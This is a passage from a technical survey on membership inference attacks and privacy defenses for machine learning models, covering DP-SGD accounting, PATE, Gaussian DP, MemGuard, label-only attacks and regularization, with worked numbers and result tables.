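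2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum norm C, by dividing it by the larger of 1 and (its norm / C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry, and divide by L.
5. Move the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the result.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

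Suppose C = 1 and the model has only two parameters. One record's gradient is (1.8, 2.4), which has norm 3. Clipping divides it by 3, giving (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1 and the same direction. A second record's gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has norm 0.5. This is below the maximum, so clipping divides the gradient by 1 and leaves it unchanged. The first record had six times as much influence as the second before clipping and has twice as much afterwards.

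Clipping ensures that adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, so the developer can choose the noise without knowing anything about the records. The noise multiplier σ is the noise's standard deviation divided by C. With σ = 4 and C = 1, one patient contributes at most 1 to the sum, while the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 4. But if 600 patients each contribute 0.5 in the same direction, their total is 300, and the noise hardly affects it. The model can therefore learn what many patients have in common even though the noise hides what is peculiar to one of them.

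If C is too small, the sum of the clipped gradients may point in a different direction from the true gradient. If C is too large, the developer has to add more noise, because the noise is proportional to C. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median norm of the unclipped gradients. Whatever the value of C, training becomes less precise, and the model usually loses some accuracy.

DP-SGD also reduces overfitting. In Abadi and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, accuracy on training and test records stayed close, whereas in ordinary training the gap widened with every pass through the data. The privacy proof does not rely on this and would still hold for a model with a wide gap.

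### Adding up the privacy cost

Each step uses the data again and gives an attacker a little more evidence. The simplest way to bound the total privacy loss is to add up ε and δ over all the steps, but after thousands of steps the sums are too large to give a useful guarantee. A procedure that calculates a tighter bound is called a privacy accountant.

Accountants make use of two facts. A record takes part in only a fraction q of the steps, and the attacker does not know which. The evidence from different steps also partly cancels out. To measure it, researchers use the privacy loss, the logarithm of

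Pr[result if the record was in] / Pr[result if the record was out].

LiRA estimates a likelihood ratio from a single confidence score. The privacy accountant works with the same kind of ratio, but for the noisy gradients, whose distribution the developer knows. The noise makes a record look present at some steps and absent at others, so the privacy losses partly cancel and their total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

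The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues bounds certain averages of the privacy loss at each step. These bounds can be added, and a formula converts the sum into an ε for any chosen δ. In their example, with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, the best general method available at the time gave ε = 9.34 after 100 epochs, and the moments accountant gave 1.26. An epoch is one pass through the data on average. After 400 epochs, the figures were 24.22 and 2.55.

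For an attacker allowed an FPR of 0.1%, an ε of 9.34 rules out almost nothing, while an ε of 1.26 limits the TPR to about 0.35%. Both values describe the same training run and differ only in how ε was calculated, so a large ε may reflect a weak proof rather than a model that leaks. The numbers also show that ε grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training, so four times as much training about doubles it.

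Since then, researchers have built numerical accountants that calculate the total privacy loss almost exactly. According to *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025), these accountants' results nearly match what an attacker can achieve by choosing the whole training set, however artificial. More precise calculation can therefore improve the guarantee only slightly unless the proof also assumes a weaker attacker or a less extreme data set.

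### Noisy votes instead of noisy gradients

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) introduced PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, which is another way to get a provable guarantee. The developer splits the private records into separate groups and trains one model, a teacher, on each. The developer then collects unlabeled records that are not private. The teachers vote on a label for each of these records, the developer adds random noise to the vote counts, and the record gets the label with the highest noisy count. A new model, the student, trains on these records and labels, and the developer releases only the student.

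Removing one patient affects only the teacher that trained on that patient's record. At worst, this teacher changes its vote, so one count falls by one and another rises by one. With Laplace noise of scale 1/γ on every count, each answer satisfies DP with ε = 2γ and δ = 0. For γ = 0.05, each answer has ε = 0.1. Adding these gives ε = 10 for 100 answers, while the formula in the 2016 paper, which uses the moments accountant, gives about 5.8 at δ = 0.00001. After that, the student can answer any number of questions without increasing ε, since it has never used the private records.

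An answer reveals least when the teachers agree. Suppose there are 220 teachers, two possible labels and the same noise. If the vote is 180 to 40, the noise makes the minority label win about 0.21% of the time, and one more teacher joining the minority raises that to about 0.22%. If the vote is 110 to 110, one changed vote lowers a label's chance of winning from 50% to 47.5%. *Differentially Private Deep Learning with Smooth Sensitivity* (2020) uses a tighter bound on the privacy loss when the teachers agree strongly. This bound depends on the private votes, so the developer can reveal something about them by publishing the exact total privacy loss.

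PATE works with any kind of teacher model because its privacy proof uses only the teachers' votes. The teachers can overfit to any degree, provided they stay secret. However, PATE needs suitable public records, whereas DP-SGD can train on the private records alone. A clinic that treats a rare disease may not find any suitable public records, and splitting its few patients' records among many teachers would leave each teacher with very little data.

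### One curve in place of two numbers

A single (ε, δ) pair describes a DP-SGD run's privacy guarantee only roughly. Every run satisfies many pairs, with a larger δ for a smaller ε, and each pair limits the attacker differently. Dong and colleagues proposed stating the complete limit as a trade-off curve, which gives the smallest share of members that an attack can miss at each FPR. This is the ROC curve of the best possible attack, flipped vertically.

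For one family of curves, a single number is enough. Imagine that someone draws one number, either from a bell curve centered on 0 or from one centered on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker has to guess which. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as this guess. In symbols,

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker must flag only numbers above 3.09. If μ = 1, a number from the shifted curve passes that threshold 1.8% of the time. The invented record used earlier to explain LiRA, with "in" and "out" scores three standard deviations apart, corresponds to μ = 3, and there the attacker caught a member 46% of the time at the same FPR.

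Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private. The first four columns below come from the formulas and tables of Kulynych and Honkela. The last column shows what someone would conclude from the (ε, δ) pair alone.

| μ | ε at δ = 0.00001 | Highest accuracy, even odds | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from μ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from ε and δ |
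|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 52% | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 55% | 0.23% | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 60% | 0.48% | 0.74% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 69% | 1.8% | 8.1% |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 77% | 5.6% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 84% | 14% | over 99.9% |

For strong guarantees, the (ε, δ) pair and the full curve agree. For weak ones, the pair makes the protection look far worse than it is. Gomez and colleagues give a real example, a large image classifier trained with DP-SGD. Its full curve limits the TPR to 61% at an FPR of 10%, whereas the pair at δ = 0.00001 would permit 99.95%. An ε of 8 rules out almost nothing if the developer reports only that, but the full curve may rule out a good deal, so the protection is not always as weak as the first table suggests.

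Values of ε at different values of δ are also not comparable. In one realistic example from Gomez and colleagues, a procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private in every respect than another with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Developers usually set δ according to data set size, so comparisons of published ε values can easily be misleading.

A Gaussian curve fits DP-SGD well because training combines many small, noisy steps. Dong and colleagues proved that the combined trade-off curve of many such steps approaches a Gaussian one, much as sums of many random numbers approach a bell curve. For a finite run, the Gaussian curve is an approximation and may understate the leakage. Gomez and colleagues therefore compute the trade-off curve numerically and report the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve doesn't understate the leakage at any FPR. For the image classifier, this μ described the curve with an error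 of 0.1% by their measure, compared with 21.7% for the (ε, δ) pair.

Organizations that already have a limit on ε can convert it to a limit on μ. Kulynych and Honkela matched the two scales on several measures of attack success and recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious rule, so a limit of ε = 1 becomes μ = 0.2. They suggest μ = ε/3 when very unlikely events do not matter.

### Formulas for the attacker's accuracy

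A developer who cares only about membership inference can skip ε altogether. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, derived a formula for the attacker's advantage, TPR − FPR, directly from the settings of DP-SGD. In their game, the attacker knows two candidate records and has to say which one was in the data. The evidence at each step is the record's clipped gradient plus noise if the record was in the batch, and only noise if it was not. Over T steps there are 2^T possible patterns of taking part, each with its own bell curve. Cherubin and colleagues replaced this mixture with one bell curve centered on the average. The distance between two bell curves has a known formula, which gives

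advantage ≤ erf(q√T / (√2 × σ)) + an error term.

The erf expression is the share of a standard bell curve within q√T/σ of its center. If a developer wants to limit every attack to 51% accuracy, an advantage of 0.02, and plans 5,000 steps, the formula gives q ≈ 0.00035σ. With σ = 2 and 100,000 records, batches can contain about 70 records on average.

The error term comes from replacing the mixture, and Cherubin and colleagues give only its order of magnitude, √(qT)/σ, so the erf expression is an estimate and not a guarantee. They compared it with a numerical accountant at q = 0.001. For σ of at least 1, the difference was at most 0.01 for up to 50 epochs and about 0.02 at 100 epochs. For σ below 1, the difference was large, and they advise against using the formula. Even 0.01 would be half of the advantage in the example, so a careful developer would use the formula to choose settings quickly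 and then confirm them with an accountant.

A limit on the advantage also limits the TPR, since TPR ≤ FPR + advantage, but only loosely when the FPR is low. In one setting that Cherubin and colleagues examined, it limited the TPR to 12.8% at an FPR of 10%, while the full trade-off curve limited it to 11.3%. At an FPR of 1%, the two limits were 3.8% and 1.2%. The limit from the advantage never falls below the advantage itself, which was 2.8% in this setting, even as the FPR approaches zero.

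Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, give a formula without an error term for a different way of forming batches. In each of E epochs, every record goes into exactly one of M steps, chosen at random. For even odds,

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/4 × √((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

With M = 100, E = 10 and σ = 1.737, the limit is 55%. Ertan and van Dijk also computed the exact value for the worst case, 53.9%. Because the formula slightly overestimates this value, using it required 15% to 25% more noise than necessary in their training experiments. Their preprint is very recent (October 2026), and language models wrote the proofs under their direction. They report that they checked every line. The formula also limits only accuracy, and a limit of 55% does not by itself rule out an attack that identifies 10% of members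 with no false positives.

### What the guarantee depends on

DP protects whatever the developer counts as one record, which researchers call the privacy unit. Abadi and colleagues used one image with its label. In a clinic's data the unit might be one visit, although a patient cares about all of their visits. Dong and colleagues proved that a guarantee of μ for one record becomes kμ for a group of k. If μ = 0.5 for one visit, an attacker at an FPR of 0.1% finds at most 0.48% of members. For all ten visits of one patient, μ is 5 and the limit rises to 97%.

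The developer can avoid this by choosing the patient as the unit. DP-SGD then clips the combined gradient of all of a patient's records, and PATE gives all of them to the same teacher. The same problem arises with text, because developers often cut documents into fixed-length sequences and treat each sequence as one record. A long letter then counts as several records, and a phone number that appears in 50 sequences has much weaker protection than one that appears once.

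The developer also has to state whether the guarantee covers adding or removing a unit, or replacing one. The definition above compares data with and without a record. In the membership game described at the start, the challenger replaces the candidate with a substitute, which is one removal and one addition, so ε doubles in the worst case. A guarantee of ε = 1 for adding or removing a record therefore limits the TPR in that game to about 0.74% at an FPR of 0.1%, not 0.27%.

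Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. If a hospital stores the same scan twice, removing one copy leaves the other. The guarantee for a single record does not limit what the model reveals about both. Abadi and colleagues treat correlated records as a group, so protection weakens as the group grows. The records of relatives with similar genetic data, or of patients from one outbreak, may be correlated in less obvious ways. The guarantee still limits the effect of each person's own record, but not what an attacker can infer about that person from the other records.

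Tuning adds to the privacy loss, because developers usually train many models on the private data with different settings and keep the best. If a developer released ten models, each with μ = 0.5, the combined μ would be 0.5 × √10, or about 1.6, and the limit on the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would rise from 0.48% to 6.6%. Releasing only the best model results in a smaller loss, and Abadi and colleagues point to a theorem for that case. Ertan and van Dijk avoided the loss from tuning by choosing their settings in advance on public data. Setting C from the median gradient norm, as Abadi and colleagues suggest, also uses the private records, so a strict accounting has to include it.

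For the guarantee to hold, the code must do exactly what the proof describes. Batch normalization, a common network layer, adjusts each record using the others in its batch, so one patient's data affects other patients' gradients. Clipping each gradient separately then no longer limits that patient's influence. Cherubin and colleagues also note that privacy accountants are prone to programming and rounding errors.

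The way batches are formed also often differs from what the privacy analysis assumes. Abadi and colleagues shuffled the records and divided them into batches, but their analysis assumed that each record joined a batch independently. A guarantee proved for independent sampling does not automatically hold for shuffled batches. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) proves that for one shuffled epoch of M steps, any σ below 1/√(2 ln M) leaves the worst-case attacker a definite advantage over guessing. For 1,000 steps this threshold is 0.27, far below the noise in the examples above, so the result rules out strong guarantees only for runs with very little noise.

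### What the limit leaves open

The standard privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes a stronger attacker than most real ones. Abadi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the training method, sees the parameters and may control all the other records. Cherubin and colleagues note that their own analysis, like earlier ones, also lets the attacker see the model after every step. A clinic that publishes only the final model reveals less, so its patients may be safer than the proof guarantees. Cherubin and colleagues tried but failed to prove a tighter limit for this case.

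An experiment by Ertan and van Dijk suggests why it is difficult to prove a tighter limit for published models. They built a simple linear model for which they could calculate the best attack on the final parameters alone. At the noise level where their formula gives 55%, this attack is right 53.91% of the time, almost the proven limit of 53.94%. Hiding the intermediate steps gave practically no protection. Any tighter limit must therefore rely on some property of real neural networks that this model lacks.

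Real networks may well leak less. Ertan and van Dijk attacked an image classifier with the same 55% limit, and their attack was right only 51.3% of the time. The target was a photograph of a cat labeled "deer", the kind of record that is usually easiest to detect. That result does not show whether the network leaked so little or a better attack would have come closer to 53.9%. The proof does not answer this either, because it limits what the training procedure can reveal about any record in any data set and does not measure what one trained model reveals about its own patients. If a developer needs σ so low that ε is 8 or more, the model may still be hard to attack, but most of the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

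## Defenses that alter the model's outputs

Most of the attacks described so far use the target model's confidence scores. A developer can defend against them by making the scores less precise or withholding them. This requires no change to training, so it also works on a model that is already deployed. Such defenses are heuristic, meaning they are supported by experiments but not by proof.

### Returning less detail

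Shokri and colleagues tested three restrictions on models that sort shopping records and hospital stays into 100 labels. Without any restriction, their attack was right for 92% of the shopping records and 83% of the hospital stays, against 50% for guessing. One restriction returns scores only for the few most likely labels, and another rounds every score. A third raises the temperature of the softmax, the last step of a neural network, which turns a raw number z for each label into a probability:

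p_i = e^(z_i / t) / Σ_j e^(z_j / t).

The temperature t is normally 1. With three labels and raw numbers of 5, 2 and 1, the scores are then 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. At t = 5 they become 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22. The labels stay in the same order, but the model looks much less certain.

None of these restrictions hides much. *ML-Leaks* showed that the three highest scores are enough for a strong attack, and *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* cites several studies in which returning only part of the scores had little effect on the attacker's success. An attacker who knows the temperature t can undo it by raising each score to the power t and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Rounding does destroy some information that LiRA depends on, since 0.97 and 0.999 both become 1.0 when rounded to one decimal, but an attacker can still distinguish a record with a score of 0.98 from one with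 a score of 0.6.

### MemGuard

*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) proposed a more deliberate way to change the scores. The attacker often uses a classifier that reads the scores and predicts "member" or "non-member". MemGuard adds small, carefully chosen noise to the scores before the user receives them, to make this classifier give a wrong answer. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers usually study adversarial examples as a threat to the developer's model, but MemGuard uses them against the attacker's classifier.

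The defender does not know which classifier the attacker uses, so the defender trains a substitute on the target model's scores for known members and non-members. Adversarial examples made for one classifier often also fool others trained for the same task. Let s be the list of true scores for a query, n the noise, and g(s + n) the probability of membership that the substitute assigns to the noisy scores. The defender chooses a random way of drawing n that minimizes

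| E[g(s + n)] − 0.5 |,

where E is the average over the random draws, subject to these conditions:

- The label with the highest score stays the same.
- The average distortion, E[Σ_j |n_j|], is at most a budget B.
- The noisy scores are still probabilities, so none is negative and they add up to one.

The target is 0.5 because an attacker who knows about the defense could exploit any other value. If the noise always made the substitute's prediction wrong, the attacker would only have to reverse the prediction.

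Searching over every possible distribution of noise is too hard, so Jia and colleagues split the problem into two phases. In the first, the defender looks for a single noise vector r, as small as possible, that brings the substitute's output to 0.5 without changing the label. The defender adjusts the raw numbers z instead of the scores, because the softmax then guarantees valid probabilities. Gradient descent minimizes a weighted sum of three penalties: the distance of the substitute's output from 0.5, a term that applies if another label overtakes the predicted one, and the distortion. The defender repeats the search with ten times the weight on the distortion each time, and keeps the last solution that satisfies the conditions.

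In the second phase, the defender adds r with probability p and otherwise returns the true scores. If r brings the substitute closer to 0.5, the best choice is

p = min(B / Σ_j |r_j|, 1).

Suppose the true scores are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the substitute gives a membership probability of 0.85. In the first phase, the defender finds that changing the scores to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, a distortion of 0.60, would lower this probability to 0.5. With a budget of 0.3, the defender returns the altered scores half of the time, so the substitute's average output is 0.675. With a budget of 0.6, the defender would always return them, and the average would be 0.5.

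MemGuard uses a random number to decide whether to alter the model's output for a record. It derives this number from the record itself, so the same query always gets the same answer. If it drew a new number for every query, an attacker could submit the same record many times, see both the true and altered outputs, and work out from their frequencies which was true. MemGuard coarsens the record's values before deriving the number so that tiny changes do not produce a new one.

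Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on records of places people visited, on Texas hospital stays, and on images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer. They measured how well attacks could separate each model's training records from an equal number of records not used in training.

| Data | Labels | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Best attack without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
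| Places visited | 30 | 100% | 60.3% | 81.1% |
| Hospital stays | 100 | 99.98% | 51.6% | 74.0% |
| Tissue images | 8 | 99.0% | 72.0% | 63.3% |

MemGuard reduced the accuracy of every attack on the location model to that of random guessing once the average distortion reached about 0.8. On the tissue images, a distortion of 0.7 was enough. Two of the attacks took the defense into account, one by training on noisy scores as well as true ones, the other by rounding the scores.

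MemGuard never changes a predicted label, so the model's accuracy stays the same. Jia and colleagues considered this essential in finance and health care, where even a 1% loss of accuracy may be intolerable. One of the training-based defenses they compared with MemGuard changed the label for between 18% and 56% of records. MemGuard does change the confidence scores. A distortion of 0.8 moves 0.4 of the total probability from some labels to others, enough to turn a score of 0.95 into 0.55, which a doctor who relies on the score as well as the label would notice.

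### What a correct label reveals

The promise never to change a label also limits what MemGuard can protect. Yeom and colleagues had described an attack that needs no scores at all: call a record a member if the model labels it correctly. If half of the candidates are members, its accuracy is

1/2 + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records) / 2.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* calls this the gap attack. It gives the same answers with and without MemGuard, because MemGuard doesn't change the predicted labels. The accuracies in the table above imply that the attack is about 70% accurate on the location model, 74% on the hospital model and 63% on the tissue model. On the last two data sets, that is as good as the best attack Jia and colleagues ran against the undefended model. Their finding of 50% therefore applied to the particular attacks they tried, and the gap attack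 does better with a single query.

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, confirmed this by experiment. They replaced the attacker's neural network with simple measurements that need no tuning beyond a threshold. One measurement is whether the label is correct, and another is the confidence in the correct label. A third is the entropy of the scores, which is low when the model is sure of itself. Entropy has a flaw, because a model that is certain and wrong has the same entropy as one that is certain and right, so Song and Mittal also designed a version that takes the correct label into account:

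−(1 − p_y) log p_y − Σ_{i≠y} p_i log(1 − p_i),

where p_y is the score of the correct label. It is zero for a certain and correct answer, and grows without limit as the model becomes certain of a wrong one. For the three measurements that use scores, they set a separate threshold for each label with the help of shadow models.

| Attack on models defended by MemGuard | Places visited | Hospital stays |
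|---|---|---|
| Best result with the original attacks | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| Entropy | 52.1% | 54.6% |
| Correct label only | 68.7% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the correct label | 69.1% | 74.1% |
| Modified entropy | 68.8% | 74.0% |

An attack using entropy, which ignores the correct label, does little better than guessing here, so the noise does disguise the general shape of the scores. Nearly all of the recovered accuracy comes from checking whether the predicted label is correct. MemGuard lowered the attacker's accuracy by 12 percentage points on the location data and 5 on the hospital data, compared with the best attack on each undefended model. Song and Mittal also retested adversarial regularization, a defense that changes training, and found attack accuracies of about 59% where its developers had reported 51% to 52%.

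Song and Mittal attribute Jia and colleagues' original result to weak tests. Four of the six attacks used no knowledge of the defense. The other two allowed for noise in general but not for the exact procedure that generated it. One rounded the model's outputs, which fails when the noise is large, and the other used a classifier trained to withstand noise, which often does badly on new records. Song and Mittal recommend testing against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense fully, designs the attack after the defense is fixed, and applies the same defense to the shadow models.

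The gap attack gives only weak evidence, though, that an individual patient was a member. On the location model, it flags every member but also the 61% of non-members that the model labels correctly. In a balanced pool, only about 62% of the records it flags are members, and it has no threshold that an attacker could tighten to reduce false positives. Song and Mittal's results therefore refute the claim that the defended models leak nothing, but they do not show that an attacker can confidently identify particular members. Doing that requires more information from the labels than whether they are correct.

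### Measuring the distance to the boundary

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the border between two regions is called the decision boundary. An attacker who sees only labels can still find out how far a record lies from this boundary by altering the record until the predicted label changes.

The simplest classifier with two labels shows why this distance carries the hidden signal. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of a record by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the sum into a probability p. The distance from a record to the boundary is then

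distance = log(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights. The numerator is the rescaled confidence that LiRA uses. If ‖w‖ is 2, a record with a confidence of 0.99 lies 2.3 from the boundary, and one with a confidence of 0.90 lies 1.1 away. The attacker doesn't need to know ‖w‖, since it is the same for every record and does not affect their order. Withholding p withholds nothing in this model, because anyone who can measure the distance can rank the records exactly as the scores would.

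Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the relation is only approximate for them. But training still raises the correct label's score at each training record, and usually at similar inputs too, which tends to push the boundary away from members. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, measured this on image classifiers. For the most overfitted of their CIFAR-10 models, they had to change a member by 1.08 on average before the label flipped, and a non-member by only 0.11. (The unit is the length of the change, added up over all pixels as in ordinary geometry.)

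There are several ways to estimate the distance from labels alone:

- **Walking along the boundary.** The attacker starts from some input with a different label and moves toward the record, staying close to the border. Algorithms for making adversarial examples, such as HopSkipJump, already do this using only labels.
- **Adding random noise.** The attacker submits many noisy copies of the record and counts how many keep the correct label. For records made of yes-or-no features, such as diagnoses, the attacker flips some of the answers at random.
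- **Shifting or rotating an image.** This takes only a few queries. As with LiRA, such copies help most when the developer trained on them too.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* compares the noise method with a conventional attack on the scores. The tests used the strongest form of MemGuard, which can change the scores in any way that preserves the label.

| Data | Gap attack | Score attack, no defense | Score attack, MemGuard | Noise attack, with or without MemGuard |
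|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Places visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |
| Census income | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% |

The last column needs only one set of numbers because a defense that preserves every label also preserves the decision boundary, so an attack that reads only labels receives the same answers with or without the defense. This follows logically for every defense that only disguises scores, whatever noise it adds. The paper calls such defenses confidence masking. Experiments are needed only to measure how much the labels reveal, and in three of the four rows they reveal nearly as much as the scores or slightly more. The models in those rows fit their training data far better than new data. On the census data, where that gap was small, the noise attack did no better than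 the gap attack.

Some masking defenses change a few labels. Prediction purification, for example, passes the model's scores through a second model trained to remove information from them. But the two models together form a classifier with its own decision boundary. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* argues, without testing it, that a record's distance from this new boundary would probably reveal as much as its distance from the original one.

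The same paper concludes from these results that a score attack should never do much worse than the gap attack, since the attacker could always switch. When a defense brings score attacks down to 50% accuracy while the model still does much better on its training records than on other records, the defense has made the scores misleading without removing the leak.

Li and Zhang showed that an attacker can infer membership without perturbing the candidate record. In their transfer attack, the attacker collects similar records, asks the target model to label them, and trains a local model on these labels. The local model isn't trained on the target's members, but it tends to have a lower loss on them than on non-members because the labels reflect the target's decision boundary. On the most overfitted CIFAR-10 model, this attack reached an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the gap attack. The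 attacker never has to send the candidate to the target model, so the developer can't detect the attack by looking for suspicious queries about one person.

Their boundary attack needs no data from the target's population. Like the last attack in *ML-Leaks*, it sets its threshold with random inputs, but it bases that threshold on how far each of 100 random images must be altered before the model changes its label.

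### What masking still achieves

Hiding the scores increases the number of queries an attacker needs. With scores, one query per candidate can be enough. The boundary attack in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* needed about 2,500 queries per candidate to match the best score attack on a CIFAR-10 model, and combining it with shifted images took about 12,500. At the prices of one commercial service, 2,500 queries cost around $0.25. An attacker interested in one patient can easily afford that, but testing 10,000 candidates would take 25 million queries and cost $2,500, and the provider may notice the traffic.

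Limiting queries helps less than these figures suggest. With fewer than 100 queries, the label-only attacks still beat the gap attack by four percentage points, and Li and Zhang reached an AUC of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 with 131 queries. An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts.

The more important benefit of returning only labels is some protection against attackers who want to be nearly certain that a record was in the training set, who matter most to an individual patient. *Chameleon* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2023) found that existing label-only attacks are ineffective at low FPR. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a one-shot alternative, describes them as needing many queries and performing poorly in the same range. One likely reason is that the boundary attacks above compare every record's distance with a single threshold, the same weakness that made the loss attack useless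 for finding members.

This protection may not last. Chaudhari and colleagues considerably improved label-only attacks at low false positive rates by data poisoning, which means adding chosen records to the training set. This works only where outsiders can contribute data, as when a model learns from its users' submissions. Unusual records are easier targets even without poisoning. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* picked out the 2% of records with the fewest close neighbors, and the attack was more precise when restricted to them. On these records, too, the label-only boundary attack did as well as the score attack. Only models trained with DP-SGD or with very strong regularization, a penalty on large parameters, resisted the attacks.

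Later work has kept output masking as one part of a larger defense. In *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2024) present HAMP, which first trains the model to be less sure of its training records. Then, for each query, it replaces all of the model's scores with those the model gives to a random input, which are usually low, rearranged to keep the labels in their original order. A user learns the ranking of the labels but nothing about the model's certainty. Averaged over five data sets, the two parts together cut the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% by 94%, with a loss of 0.46% in accuracy, against an attacker who knew the defense and half of the members. Since replacing the scores preserves every predicted label, any protection against label-only attacks has to come from the change in training.

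Masking does not protect against white-box access, because an attacker who holds the parameters can run the model on a candidate and read the original scores, the loss and the gradients. Jia and colleagues designed MemGuard to defend against only black-box attacks and left white-box attacks to future work, but the products they had in mind included apps on phones and other devices. Anyone who extracts the classifier from such an app can run it without the step that adds the noise.

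## Defenses that alter training without a proof

Masking a model's outputs does not stop an attacker with white-box access, so protecting the model itself requires changing how it is trained. DP-SGD does this, but a strong privacy guarantee usually lowers accuracy. Researchers have proposed many other changes to training that aim to reduce leakage with less loss of accuracy. None has a proof of privacy, so the evidence for them depends on how strong the attacks in the supporting experiments were.

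### Reducing overfitting

Overfitted models tend to leak more, so the simplest approach is to borrow the methods that developers already use against overfitting:

- An L2 penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. A network needs large parameters to change its output sharply around a single record, so the penalty discourages fitting records one by one.
- Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so the network cannot rely on a few units to recognize one record.
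- Early stopping ends training before the model fits its training records too closely.
- Data augmentation trains on altered copies of the records, such as mirrored images. A variant called mixup blends two records and their labels.
- Label smoothing replaces a label such as "100% cat" with a softer one, such as 80% cat, 10% dog and 10% frog.

*Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) compares most of these methods on the shopping records with 100 buying styles and on CIFAR-10. It recommends data augmentation but does not test it as a defense. The DP-SGD runs had ε = 2.38 on the shopping records and ε = 4.95 on CIFAR-10.

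| Training method | Shopping: accuracy on new records | Shopping: attack AUC | CIFAR-10: accuracy on new images | CIFAR-10: attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 0.573 | 87.9% | 0.603 |
| Early stopping | 89.6% | 0.551 | 87.9% | 0.602 |
| L2, λ = 0.0005 | 89.3% | 0.533 | 91.5% | 0.571 |
| L2, λ = 0.001 | 88.4% | 0.522 | 89.6% | 0.581 |
| L2, λ = 0.005 | 76.2% | 0.509 | 59.7% | 0.501 |
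| L2, λ = 0.0005, with 25% dropout | 87.1% | 0.519 | 91.8% | 0.560 |
| L2, λ = 0.0005, with 50% dropout | 84.5% | 0.514 | 84.9% | 0.536 |
| Label smoothing | 88.5% | 0.594 | 86.5% | 0.673 |
| DP-SGD | 61.2% | 0.504 | 59.6% | 0.500 |

On the shopping records, the strongest L2 penalty brought the AUC close to that of DP-SGD, and the model was 15 percentage points more accurate than with DP-SGD. Mild penalties gave higher accuracy than ordinary training. On the images, the strongest penalty reduced accuracy as much as DP-SGD did. Label smoothing made both models easier to attack. Khalil and colleagues suggest that it leaves a recognizable pattern in the model's outputs for its training records.

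The study used two attacks, one based on the loss and the other on the entropy of the scores, and reported AUC and advantage. Both attacks apply a single threshold to all records, so they mostly detect overfitting, which an L2 penalty reduces by design. With λ = 0.005, the shopping model was 77.8% accurate on its training records and 76.2% accurate on new ones. The gap attack, which only checks whether the model predicts the correct label, would have an advantage of 1.6% against this model, compared with 1.7% for the attacks in the study.

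The result therefore shows that a strong L2 penalty can remove most of the average difference between members and non-members, but not that it protects each patient as DP-SGD does. With ε = 2.38 and a very small δ, no attack on any record can have a TPR above about 1.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. The L2 model has no such limit, and a per-record attack like LiRA might find some members easily. Khalil and colleagues list TPR at low FPR among the measures they want to add.

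Khalil and colleagues looked at which members remained detectable in their best image model, the one with mild L2 and 25% dropout. These images lay mostly at the edges of their classes, such as a cat behind a red net and a tiny bird in a large sky. A method that highlights the pixels behind a decision often pointed to irrelevant details, such as the net. They selected these images by their low loss, which is a weak sign of membership, but studies with stronger attacks also find that outliers are the most exposed.

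### Training against an attacker

In 2018, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr proposed adversarial regularization, which makes an attacker part of training. It looks for the classifier f that minimizes

L(f) + λ × max_h G(h, f),

where L(f) is the usual loss, h is an attack classifier that reads the outputs of f, and G(h, f) is the attacker's gain, a measure of how well h separates the training records from others. The developer alternates between two steps: improving the attack classifier against the current model, and then adjusting the model to lower both its own loss and the attacker's gain. The weight λ determines how much accuracy the developer gives up. The attack classifier also needs examples of non-members, so the developer has to keep some records out of training.

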